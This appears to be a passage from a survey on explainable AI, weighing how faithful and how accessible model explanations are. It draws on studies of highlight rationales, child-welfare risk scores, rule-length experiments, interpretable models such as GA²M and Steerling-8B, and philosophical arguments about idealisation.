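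Ranking factors by what each correction would achieve alone would solve this case, but it fails in others. Suppose the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking attributes the penalty to neither factor. Shanklin and colleagues do not choose between the rankings. Both would list factors that the model used, but they differ on which count as principal. More experiments on the model cannot settle this, because the answer depends on whether the notice is meant to divide responsibility or to help people correct their records.

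### What readers take an explanation to claim

Explanations that highlight words don't specify how to interpret the highlights. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines systems in which a selector reads the whole text and highlights some words, and a predictor then makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers commonly accept the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably received no other input.

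Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a film review that calls a history of Iran interesting and expresses disappointment only at its length. The selector has learned that the word "Iran" is a more reliable sign of a negative review than "disappointed" is, so it classifies the review as negative because of "Iran". But it has also learned to highlight the kinds of words that people highlight, so it passes only "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". The highlight is faithful in the technical sense, and it would pass a sufficiency test on the predictor. Yet a reader would wrongly conclude that the system based its decision on the expression of disappointment, when replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the decision.

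A selector could also encode its answer in the position of the highlights, for example by marking words near the start of positive reviews and near the end of negative ones. Jacovi and Goldberg tested for such a signal by training a separate program to guess the decisions from the positions alone. On film reviews with two possible labels, where chance is 50%, the program was right 69% of the time for one system and 54% for another. On one other dataset, it did no better than chance for one of the systems. The results show that nothing in the design prevented the predictors from using the positions, but they don't prove that the predictors did so, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge.

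People can read a highlight in several ways, for example as a summary of everything that informed the decision, or as evidence supporting a decision the system had already made on other grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation aligned if the process behind it matches how people interpret it. They propose reversing the order of work, so that the predictor decides from the full text and the selector then finds words that lead the predictor to the same decision. This guarantees that the highlight is evidence, but not that it is a summary. A system that relied on "Iran" could still highlight "disappointed" if that word alone also produced "negative", which would mislead anyone who took the highlight for the whole reason.

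An explanation of a model's internal feature may predict exactly how the output will change when someone turns the feature down, yet give the feature a misleading label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a feature labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. They call accurate prediction causal faithfulness and accurate labelling semantic faithfulness.

Readers therefore affect faithfulness mainly by determining what an explanation claims. Most tests still need only the model. A researcher can swap "Iran" for "Hawaii", disable a circuit, or vary gender and watch the "sports" feature. Free-text explanations are the hardest to test. Sun points out that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so it is unclear whether current tests of written explanations measure faithfulness or only whether a model's statements agree with each other. Text descriptions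 of a network's internal activity raise similar doubts. Some researchers do involve readers, using how well they predict a model's outputs as a test of faithfulness. For a highlight or a circuit, experiments on the model can show which claims are true, but researchers have to ask readers which of those claims they think the explanation makes.

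## Accessibility compared with plausibility, simplicity and satisfaction

### An explanation, a reader and a purpose

An explanation's accessibility depends on who is reading it and for what purpose. A different reader or purpose can make the same wording more or less accessible.

Suppose a model gives children a risk score, and the explanation of one child's score lists ten facts about the case. The largest entry is "age under 1: positive contribution, 3 points". A data scientist knows that a positive contribution raises the model's output, so when asked whether the child's age raised or lowered the score, they correctly answer "raised". A social worker may take "positive" to mean good news for the child and answer "lowered". Both can correctly say which fact affected the score most, because they only need to find the largest number.

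This explanation's accessibility depends on the reader. If ten data scientists and ten social workers like these answered the first question, the average score would be 50%, which could be mistaken for the result of guessing.

An explanation's purpose can also affect what it should contain. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, to improve the system. The passenger may only need to know that the car was trying to save a life. A court wants to know which rules led to the decision, to assign responsibility for the damage. An explanation that serves the developer well could be useless to the other two, however much time they spent on it.

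The same explanation can be harder for some readers to follow than for others, as a small study in *XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The researchers built a display that shows if-then rules alongside several sets of importance scores for the same model. Three specialists tried it and found it useful for identifying influential inputs, but the one with no background in explainable AI found it harder to connect the rules to the scores. With only three participants, the study can't show how common this difficulty is.

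Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) argue in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that nobody can set or measure interpretability directly. Designers can change features such as the number of inputs a model uses, and researchers can measure outcomes such as how well people predict the model's output or notice its mistakes. A design change may improve one of these outcomes and worsen another. On this view, a researcher who calls an explanation "interpretable" has not said which readers could use it, or for what.

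### How wording confused child welfare screeners

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied readers who knew their own field well but had little experience of machine learning. They worked with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate. A team spends five to ten minutes on each report. The county was introducing a model that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home in the next two years and converts this estimate into a risk score from 1 to 20.

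The model was a regression, which adds up weighted facts about a case. Researchers often call such models interpretable by design because anyone can inspect the weights. This one used 461 facts, such as the ages of the child and parents and any past reports. Zytek and colleagues built a tool, also called Sibyl, whose main page showed how much each fact had raised or lowered a child's score.

Much of the confusion came from how the tool presented these facts. It displayed some as statements marked "true" or "false", so an only child's record might read "child has siblings: false". One participant found this hard to interpret and asked for direct statements, and the final version would say "child does not have siblings". Age appeared both as a number and as a series of yes/no bands, so a band could have a large effect while the number had almost none, which seemed contradictory. Zytek and colleagues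 merged these entries and added up their contributions. They also replaced "feature" with "factor", the screeners' own word, and used "risk factors" and "protective factors" instead of "positive" and "negative".

None of these changes altered the model. A fact contributes the same amount to the score whether the screen shows "has siblings: false" or "does not have siblings", so the new wording could make the explanation easier to use without making it less faithful.

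Zytek and colleagues conclude that for people who use a model's predictions, the interpretability of the factors "may be most important". Their study shows that using a simple form of model, a regression, was not enough to make the explanations clear. They didn't compare it with a more complex model that used equally clear factors, so the study doesn't show that wording generally matters more than simplicity. The regression was also simple only in form, since it had 461 inputs. The evidence consists of comments and self-reports from 13 screeners and 12 data or social scientists, who worked through test cases with artificial data. Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether anyone made better decisions.

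### Plausibility

An explanation can be easy to understand and still seem absurd. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues give the example of a model that looks for cancer in medical images. A map of the areas that influenced its diagnosis may highlight the hospital's name, printed on the image. In words, the explanation would be "the model predicts cancer when it sees the name of this hospital". Most people can understand that sentence and work out that covering the name might change the diagnosis, and that the model may fail at other hospitals. But hardly anyone would accept a hospital's name as a reason to diagnose cancer.

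"Plausible" can mean two things here. A radiologist who has heard of such faults may find it believable that the model relies on the name, but consider the name a ridiculous basis for a diagnosis. The explanation is plausible as a description of the model but implausible as medical reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is, which could cover either sense. Pinto and Paquette use the term to mean agreement with human intuition. Their example of an implausible explanation is that a model judged a student disengaged because the student did well on a problem.

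Pinto and Paquette claim that plausibility is a prerequisite for intelligibility because it helps people make sense of things. The hospital example contradicts this claim, because people understand the explanation but reject the reasoning it describes. Pinto and Paquette also say that when a faithful explanation is implausible, its implausibility is evidence of a problem with the model. That seems right, but readers must understand the explanation to draw that conclusion, and they could not do so if intelligibility required plausibility.

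An experiment with made-up rules also suggests that people can follow an explanation that matches none of their expectations. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people to apply rules about what aliens eat. One rule recommends dairy or vegetables for an alien who is calm, or who is grumpy on a rainy day. The researchers chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge, and participants were still too accurate to have been guessing. The experiment is weaker evidence than the hospital example, because its rules are arbitrary, whereas the hospital explanation contradicts what people believe.

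A weaker version of Pinto and Paquette's claim may still be true. Implausibility can make an explanation harder to use even when the reader understands it. In the Sibyl study, one screener saw an explanation in which missing dates of birth for two parents had substantially lowered a child's risk score. The screener, who had evidently read the entry correctly, wrote "I can't imagine is protective" about it. Such a reader may suspect that the software is broken, or that they have misunderstood the display, and may stop using the explanation. How much this matters depends on the explanation's purpose. An auditor looking for faults would want to see this entry first, while a screener with a few minutes per case may find it a distraction.

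An explanation can also convince people without helping them understand the model any better. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they follow the model more often when it is right and make better decisions. The highlights never describe how the model reached its answer, but the system would score well in a study that measured only the quality of people's decisions. To detect the problem, researchers would have to ask questions that depend on the explanation's content, such as whether removing a highlighted word would change the model's answer.

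Real users also report more trust when a model or its explanation agrees with their own views. Zytek and colleagues asked screeners what had made them trust the model more or less. The most common reason for trusting it, given in ten answers, was that the score matched the screener's intuition, and three more answers said that the explanation matched it. An explanation that gains trust this way may teach the reader nothing new about the model.

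### Measuring simplicity by size

Simplicity is easier to measure than accessibility because a program can count the parts of an explanation. The usual measures are the length of a rule, the number of inputs a model or explanation uses, and sparsity, which is how few of the available parts have a non-zero value. The complexity penalty in LIME is one such measure.

The usual argument for limiting an explanation's size comes from psychology. As Lage and colleagues recount, George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. But an item can be a "chunk" of several smaller pieces. The letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, because there are then three items instead of nine. This works only for readers who know the three American agencies. The number of items therefore depends partly on the reader, although a program that counts letters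 would always report nine.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On Quantitative Aspects of Model Interpretability*, propose several counts for different kinds of explanation. For an explanation that consists of examples, they count the examples. For a list of input scores, they count the scores that are not zero. They also define "effective complexity", which ignores inputs that have little effect on the prediction:

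*k*\* = the smallest *k* for which the expected error is below ε when the top *k* inputs stay fixed and the others vary

Here the top inputs are those with the highest scores, and ε is the error that the researcher is willing to tolerate.

The number of non-zero scores in an explanation can differ from its effective complexity. The loan model, for example, approves applicants who have a guarantor, or who have both a steady income and no missed payment. For an approved applicant with all three, LIME gave the guarantor a weight of 0.75 and the other two facts 0.25 each, so the list has three non-zero scores. But the model approves anyone with a guarantor, so fixing that fact alone brings the expected error to zero, and the effective complexity is 1.

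Suppose an applicant has no income, a missed payment and no guarantor, and the guarantor again ranks first and income second. If only the lack of a guarantor stays fixed, the model approves one of the four combinations of the other facts. Assuming the combinations are equally common, its decision differs from the actual refusal 25% of the time. If the lack of income also stays fixed, the model always refuses. The effective complexity is therefore 2 with a tolerance of 10%, but only 1 with a tolerance of 30%.

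Effective complexity measures how many facts someone needs in order to know the model's decision to within a given error, not whether a particular person understands those facts. "Approved because of a guarantor" and "approved because factor 212 is false" both have one part, but only the first would mean anything to most applicants. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez suggest using their measures to choose a small number of explanations to test with people, which would make such studies cheaper rather than replace them.

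### Whether shorter rules are easier to use

Lage and colleagues tested which aspects of an explanation's size and complexity affect readers. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and presented them as the reasoning of a machine learning system. In one version the system recommended food to aliens, and in the other it recommended medicine. An on-screen dictionary defined the terms, showing, for example, which foods counted as grains.

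Each participant answered questions about which recommendation followed from the rules, whether a given recommendation was consistent with them, and whether a change in the alien's circumstances would change the answer. One experiment varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's conclusion (2 or 5). Another introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, each a combination of conditions that came up repeatedly. It either named and defined each concept on a separate line or wrote out the conditions in full wherever they were needed. A third varied how many times the same condition appeared, from 2 to 5.

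The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. They excluded most of the others for failing the practice questions. The table gives their estimates of how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rules | Extra seconds, medicine | Extra seconds, food |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
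| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Naming concepts instead of writing them out | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

According to these estimates, going from two rules to ten slows a reader by eight or nine seconds, and going from one new concept to five slows a reader by about 24 seconds. The effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically significant in both versions. The effects of length were significant in only one version, and the effect of repetition was significant in neither. An earlier paper, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), also found that extra lines and new concepts slowed people down much more than repetition did.

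Named concepts slowed readers down, although Lage and colleagues had predicted that they would save time. In the loan example, a bank could write "approve if the applicant has a steady income and no missed payment, or has a guarantor". It could also define "sound" as having a steady income and no missed payment, and then write "approve if the applicant is sound or has a guarantor". Definitions like this make the lines shorter, but they may have slowed readers down by making them find and combine two lines. The researchers also wondered whether familiarity with a concept matters. A loan officer who already used "sound" in this sense might not need the definition.

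None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people took longer over difficult rules instead of making more mistakes. Accuracy was much lower in earlier trials with time pressure. Excluding people who failed the practice questions may also have hidden some effects, since it removed many of those who would have struggled most.

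The findings were fairly consistent across the two settings. In 19 of the 21 cases where a factor had a significant effect in at least one setting, the effect clearly went in the same direction in both. So some changes may make rules harder to use for many readers and purposes, even though accessibility depends on both. However, the participants were fairly similar to each other. About 93% lived in the US or Canada, and the alien setting deliberately removed the differences in background knowledge that real readers would have.

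### Whether people use simpler models better

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people make better use of a model when it is small and they can see how it works. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. The model used two inputs for some participants, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and eight for others. Some could see how much each input added to the price, while others saw only the prediction.

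The researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception near the end. Everyone also saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Differences in how people behaved therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the workings of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. Those who could see the workings of the eight-input model were the worst, even compared with people who saw no workings. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments.

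Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so following it closely would have helped them. People who saw the workings of the two-input model followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input model. A third experiment measured how far people moved from their initial estimate towards the model's prediction, and again found no significant difference between these two groups.

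Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an unusual apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The most surprising result was that, in most of the experiments, people who could see this figure on the screen corrected the mistake less than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of showing the workings on correcting the mistake |
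|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half of the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | worse without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because the difference disappeared when a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The third experiment is also consistent with this, since people who had already estimated the price themselves had looked at the apartment before any model could distract them.

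The researchers found the model's weakness by examining its workings. They saw the $350,000 figure, realised that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. The same explanation was accessible to specialists looking for faults but did not help members of the public price a series of apartments. Simplicity did help the public with a different task, predicting the model's output.

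These experiments show that counting a model's inputs can't replace testing how well people do the task they will have to do. They covered only one kind of model and one kind of decision, and the participants were not property experts, so the results don't establish that small, transparent models are a bad choice in general.

### Ratings and felt understanding

In many studies, researchers use questionnaires to collect readers' opinions of an explanation. Readers typically rate its clarity, detail or usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5. Researchers often draw on the Explanation Satisfaction framework by Hoffman and colleagues. Such ratings are easy to collect and are the natural way to find out whether people like an explanation. However, they measure how well readers feel they understand, which may differ from how well they actually understand.

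Ratings sometimes agree with performance. Lage and colleagues asked participants after each question how easy the explanation was to use, before telling them whether their answer was correct. The changes that slowed people down generally also made them rate the rules as harder to use. But the participants were online workers paid for completing the study, so rules that took longer to use also lowered their hourly wage, and their ratings may partly reflect that.

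Other results show that people's ratings do not always match their behaviour. In the first experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw how the two-input model worked rated their confidence in its predictions 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw only the eight-input model's predictions. Yet they followed the predictions no more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

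In the Sibyl study, screeners found the main page helpful in 91.8% of their case analyses, and the data and social scientists found it helpful in 90.7%. But the scientists said they relied on the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One scientist, who could not follow a case description, reported deferring to the model completely. A helpfulness score does not distinguish a reader who weighs an explanation against their own knowledge from one who has no way to judge it.

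In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues compared people's ratings of trust and preference with how well those people made decisions with an AI system's help. They found that the ratings did not predict performance.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues showed explanations of individual predictions to people without technical training, in one study with 40 participants and another with 107 online workers. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. Psychologists call this an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand how something works until they have to show it. A researcher who collected only the first ratings would have overestimated how well the explanations worked.

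People may even be satisfied by something that explains nothing. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people accept "placebic" information, which has the form of an explanation but no useful content. They conclude that research on AI explanations needs to measure more than whether people accept an explanation.

A recent study of network internals shows how hard ratings can be to interpret. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) store measurements of a network's parts in structured records called Manifestation Units. A language model uses these records to answer questions in ordinary language, such as which parts of an image network respond to dogs. Fifteen people rated the answers on seven qualities adapted from Hoffman and colleagues, with nine raters for each of two networks,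 one that generates faces and one that recognises objects. The table shows the average scores out of 5 for two of the qualities.

| Raters | Comprehensibility, faces | Comprehensibility, objects | Correctness, faces | Correctness, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 4.08 | 4.48 | 4.29 | 4.45 |
| Intermediate | 4.19 | 4.05 | 4.23 | 3.99 |
| Experts | 3.75 | 3.69 | 3.63 | 3.72 |

Experts rated the answers as less comprehensible than beginners did, although they presumably knew more about the subject. They may have noticed gaps and ambiguities that beginners missed, or they may have had a higher standard for what counts as clear. Beginners may also have overestimated their understanding, as participants did in the study by Chromik and colleagues. Chouman and colleagues take the first view, calling the experts' ratings appropriately strict. But they did not test whether any of the raters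 understood the answers, so their data can't show which group understood them better.

The raters also agreed very little. On a standard measure of agreement between individual raters, where 1 is perfect, their agreement on comprehensibility was 0.05 for one network and 0.03 for the other. Chouman and colleagues attribute the disagreement to consistent differences between experts and beginners. Across all seven qualities, two raters' scores were within one point of each other 78% of the time for one network and 76% for the other, which Chouman and colleagues call strong practical agreement.

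That figure doesn't show that the raters were measuring the same thing. If they had ignored the explanations and picked 3, 4 or 5 at random, their scores would have averaged 4.0, matched exactly 33% of the time and fallen within one point of each other 78% of the time. The actual scores averaged 4.01 and 4.05 and matched exactly 32% of the time. This doesn't prove that the raters answered at random, and the gap between experts and beginners suggests that they didn't. But with nine raters for each network, there were only about three at each level of expertise, so one or two unusually generous beginners could account for much of the gap.

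The questionnaire also asked raters whether the answers accurately reflected the model's behaviour. Beginners gave average scores of 4.19 and 4.33, and experts gave 3.87 and 3.90. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judgement to test faithfulness, and by their argument these scores measure plausibility. A better check available to Chouman and colleagues was to compare the statistics quoted in each answer with the stored measurements. They could have tested understanding similarly, by asking readers which parts of the network would affect its recognition of dogs and comparing their replies with the effect of switching those parts off.

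## Whether an explanation can be both faithful and accessible

### The argument for a conflict

There is a simple argument that no explanation of a large neural network can be both fully faithful and accessible. It has three premises:

1. A large network produces each output through millions of calculations.
2. People can hold only a few things in mind at once.
3. Leaving out any part of a process makes a description of it less faithful.

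If all three are true, an explanation that people can hold in mind must leave out something true about the network. The survey *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) argues that the two criteria "almost always conflict", because any simplification of a network's full calculation sacrifices faithfulness.

There are reasons to doubt each premise. A process with millions of steps can have a short description, people can study something one part at a time, and a statement can be true without being complete.

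### Better concepts

Suppose a hotel uses a model to set room prices. In 2026 the model charges extra on every Saturday and Sunday, New Year's Day and Christmas Day, a total of 106 dates. The table compares four descriptions of when the model charges extra.

| Description | Items to remember | Dates it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 106 dates | 106 | 0 |
| The first ten of those dates | 10 | 96 |
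| "Weekends" | 1 | 2 |
| "Weekends, New Year's Day and Christmas Day" | 3 | 0 |

Someone who knew only calendar dates would see a conflict between faithfulness and accessibility, because every date they cut from the list would add an error. But the word "weekends" is both shorter and more accurate than the list of ten dates. The conflict returns only when the description already uses the right concepts, as when dropping the two holidays from the last description shortens it by two items but adds two errors.

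The argument therefore applies to the best available description, and researchers rarely know whether they have found it. If shortening an explanation makes it less faithful, the network may be too complicated for a shorter explanation, or the researchers may be describing it in the wrong terms.

Weld treats this choice of terms as a major problem. Nobody would understand an image classifier from a list of pixels, so LIME explains the classifier's decisions using patches of the picture. But the patches come from a standard program that divides up pictures without regard to how the classifier decides. Researchers who can see inside the classifier may do better by looking for parts of it that respond to something people recognise, such as an edge or an object.

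There may be no word for what an explanation has to describe. Weld points out that the features a classifier relies on are often hard to describe, as textures are, and that an explanation may have to define new terms or show patches of an image. A new term helps only readers who learn it, and Lage and colleagues found in their experiments that new concepts slowed people down more than extra rules did. "Weekends" works so well because most readers already know the word, but a reader in a country where the weekend falls on Friday and Saturday would get many dates wrong.

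### Narrower claims and follow-up questions

The explanation "The room costs more on 4 July because it is a Saturday" doesn't cover Christmas, but it is true and fully answers a guest's question about 4 July. It would be false only if someone took it to mean that the model raises the price on Saturdays and no other day.

Weld compares explaining a single case to a doctor giving the reasons for one patient's diagnosis instead of everything she knows about medicine. Mathematically, such an explanation fixes some of the model's variables and simplifies what is left. For example, the formula 3*a* + 5*ab* becomes 8*a* for everyone whose *b* is 1. This narrows the explanation's scope to those people, but the explanation is still exact for them. But Weld notes that even the explanation of a single case can be too complex to understand without approximation.

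Readers can also take in a long explanation gradually. Weld wants explanations to be interactive, so that people can ask for more detail, change the input, or ask why the model didn't give some other answer. In one example, a model correctly identifies a fish, but LIME's explanation makes the user worry that the model is relying on the background. The user asks which training pictures influenced the decision, then removes the background and runs the model again.

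This weakens the second premise, because the reader never has to hold the whole explanation in mind. It also lets people check whether the first, simple answer left out something important. But they have to know what to ask, and they need time. A software engineer investigating a fault may have a week, while the child welfare screeners in the Sibyl study had five to ten minutes per report. Weld offers the fish example as a sketch of a possible system, so it isn't evidence that people find the important omissions in practice.

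### Models that need less simplifying

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for many purposes a model simple enough to read is about as accurate as one that isn't. Rudin would use the simpler model, because people who can read the model itself don't need a separate explanation that might be unfaithful to it.

Weld describes a good example, a type of model called a GA²M, which has this form:

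*y* = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each *f*ⱼ is a curve showing how one input affects the result, and each *f*ᵢⱼ shows the joint effect of two inputs. People can look at each curve separately. Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M with 56 such components to predict deaths from pneumonia, and its curves showed it had learned the false rule that asthma lowers the risk. A medical expert could correct this error by setting the asthma component to zero. The curve for age jumped at 86 and dropped after 100, perhaps because doctors treat patients of those ages differently.

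According to Weld, GA²Ms perform about as well as neural networks on a moderate number of meaningful inputs. They do much worse on text, images and sound, which can have millions of inputs. They also become harder to read as they grow, because a reader may have to examine pairs of inputs. Fifty inputs have 1,225 possible pairs, and a thousand have 499,500.

In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs reported an attempt to bring some of this readability to language models. They first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, from broad subjects such as politics to particular programming techniques. To build it, they had a language model tag text from 6.6 million documents, grouped the tags into concepts, and had a language model name each concept. They then labelled the training text with these concepts and trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to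 use them.

Just before its output, Steerling-8B has an extra stage that rewrites the network's internal activity as a sum of concepts. The score for each possible word then divides exactly into three parts:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named concepts come from the library. The model learns the unnamed ones itself, and they have no human description. The remainder is whatever neither kind captures.

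Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without this stage, using amounts of computing power that varied about a thousandfold. The stage reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. All four of the researchers' measures of interpretability improved as the models used more computing power. These results count against the common assumption that a readable structure must weaken a language model more as it grows.

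Madsen and colleagues say that these models guarantee particular kinds of explanation, not that every part of the network is understandable. The concepts enter near the end of the calculation, and most of the network is still an ordinary neural network that works out how active each concept should be. An explanation might correctly show that the concept "football" raised the score of the word "goal" without showing why that concept was active.

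"Concept contribution," one of the four measures, is the share of a score that comes from concepts instead of the remainder. It includes both named and unnamed concepts. The table gives two invented examples.

| Word | Named concepts | Unnamed concepts | Remainder | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 4.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 94% |
| Second word | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 94% |

The measure is the same for both words, but concepts with a human name account for 80% of the first word's score and only 20% of the second's. Although the breakdown is exact in both cases, a reader would learn much less from it about the second word.

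Madsen and colleagues tested the names on eight people, who saw lists of words typical of the text labelled with each of 34 concepts and rated how well various names fitted, without knowing where the names came from. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names other people had written and 2.72 or less for names taken from related concepts. In an earlier round with 100 concepts, people rated 17% of the word lists as incoherent. So most of the tested names suit the text they label, at least as well as names people came up with. The researchers didn't test whether anyone could use Steerling-8B's explanations to understand its outputs.

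### Simplifications like those of science

Scientists routinely use descriptions they know are false. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas by treating its molecules as points that don't attract one another. Real molecules take up space and do attract one another. Philosophers of science call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and most accept that idealised models can give people real understanding.

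Some philosophers defend LIME in the same way against the objection that its weighted sum doesn't work like the network and doesn't always agree with it. They point out that the gas law doesn't work like a gas either. LIME and the gas law both leave out detail so that people can follow one pattern, and both set small effects to zero, which shows readers what they can ignore. On this view, an explanation can lose some faithfulness and still give people a good understanding of the model, even if the third premise of the conflict argument is true.

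The comparison is persuasive about what LIME could achieve, but it leaves out that physicists know when the gas law fails. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the law differs from the van der Waals equation, a more realistic formula, by less than 1% when a mole of gas (44 grams) fills 25 litres, and by about 11% when it fills one litre. Someone who receives a list of LIME's weights usually doesn't know how far from the original case they hold. The list would be closer to a scientific idealisation if it came with that range and the size of the error within it.

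Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, accepts incomplete and unrealistic explanations, provided they are brief and predict what the system will do. Zerilli compares them to the reasons people give for their own decisions. A council that bans tall buildings could publish brain scans of its members, but it is more useful to hear that they wanted to protect local recreation areas. If reasons like this are good enough for judging human decisions, Zerilli argues, they should normally be good enough for judging a machine that does the same job. The explanation need only let people predict the machine's decisions as accurately as they could predict a person's decisions from that person's reasons.

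People can sometimes use a short explanation to predict well what a complicated system will do. Zerilli cites Dressel and Farid, who examined a tool that used 137 variables to estimate whether offenders would commit another crime. Dressel and Farid could predict the tool's results from just two variables, the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

However, an explanation can pass Zerilli's test and still name the wrong cause. Zerilli imagines a risk model that doesn't use race but does use criminal history and age, which are both correlated with race. Zerilli says an explanation that cites race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicted the scores accurately. That seems right for a regulator who wants to know whether the model treats racial groups differently, but it is wrong for a prisoner who wants to challenge a score. Correcting the race on the prisoner's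 record would change nothing, while correcting a mistake in the criminal history, which the explanation doesn't mention, might change the score.

Zerilli's claim applies only to explanations used to judge whether a decision was justified, and it has exceptions even there. People need a deeper account if the short one predicts poorly, or if they can't interpret a strange correlation the system relies on. Engineers also need one to repair faults or improve the system. Zerilli concedes that short explanations will work poorly when many inputs matter equally, because a list that leaves some out may predict badly and a full list may be too long to read. In such cases, the argument that faithfulness and accessibility conflict still holds.

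### Whether networks must be understandable

The replies so far assume that there are concepts in which people could understand a network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* states this assumption as a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form is that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. The paper doesn't argue that either form is true, but holds that research on network internals can't succeed unless at least the weak form is.

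The conjecture is about networks that generalise, which means they use patterns from their training data to handle new cases. A pattern can have a short description, as the hotel's prices did, but a network that has memorised 10,000 unrelated phone numbers has no complete description much shorter than the numbers themselves. A short description isn't necessarily accessible, though. The paper points out that a compressed computer file is smaller than the original but not obviously easier to understand.

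"Alien concepts" would count against the conjecture. These are concepts that matter to a network's calculations but that people can't understand, even with good explanations and tools. An unfamiliar concept isn't necessarily alien, because people may be able to learn it. One important alien concept would refute the strong form of the conjecture, but the weak form would be refuted only if such concepts accounted for most of the important behaviour.

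It would be hard to show that a concept is alien. Suppose researchers found a pattern of activity that strongly affected a network's answers, and nobody could learn to predict when it would appear, even after years of study. That would be evidence against the conjecture, but a supporter could reply that nobody had yet found the right explanation. The paper also leaves it to later work to define how to measure "most" behaviour and which intelligences the principle covers. Until someone does, repeated failures could make the conjecture less believable but couldn't refute it.

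The strong form is the claim that people could understand a network given enough time, good explanations and aids to memory. Even if this is true, it wouldn't make every network accessible, because a loan applicant with ten minutes and no training has none of these. The conflict argument could therefore be right about most people who receive explanations, even if it is wrong about humanity as a whole.

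### Explanations that fail on one side

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, describe two opposite ways an explanation can fail. It may be "formally faithful yet socially unintelligible", or it may be easy to understand while nobody knows whether it is true of the model. They encountered both failures in a study of programs that detect fake product reviews.

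The researchers first interviewed ten people about how they recognise a fake review. The interviewees looked for signs such as exaggerated praise, a lack of personal detail and text that read like advertising. The researchers put these signs into instructions for ChatGPT, which decided whether each review was fake and explained the decision in everyday language. They then asked 166 people to compare these explanations with highlights of the words that had most influenced an existing detection program. Each person did this for six reviews, on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

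People strongly preferred the written explanations, by an average of 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. One participant found the highlights "quite difficult to follow", and others thought they were arbitrary. Real and fake reviews often use the same words, so a highlighted word may affect the program's decision without giving a reader any reason to think the review is fake.

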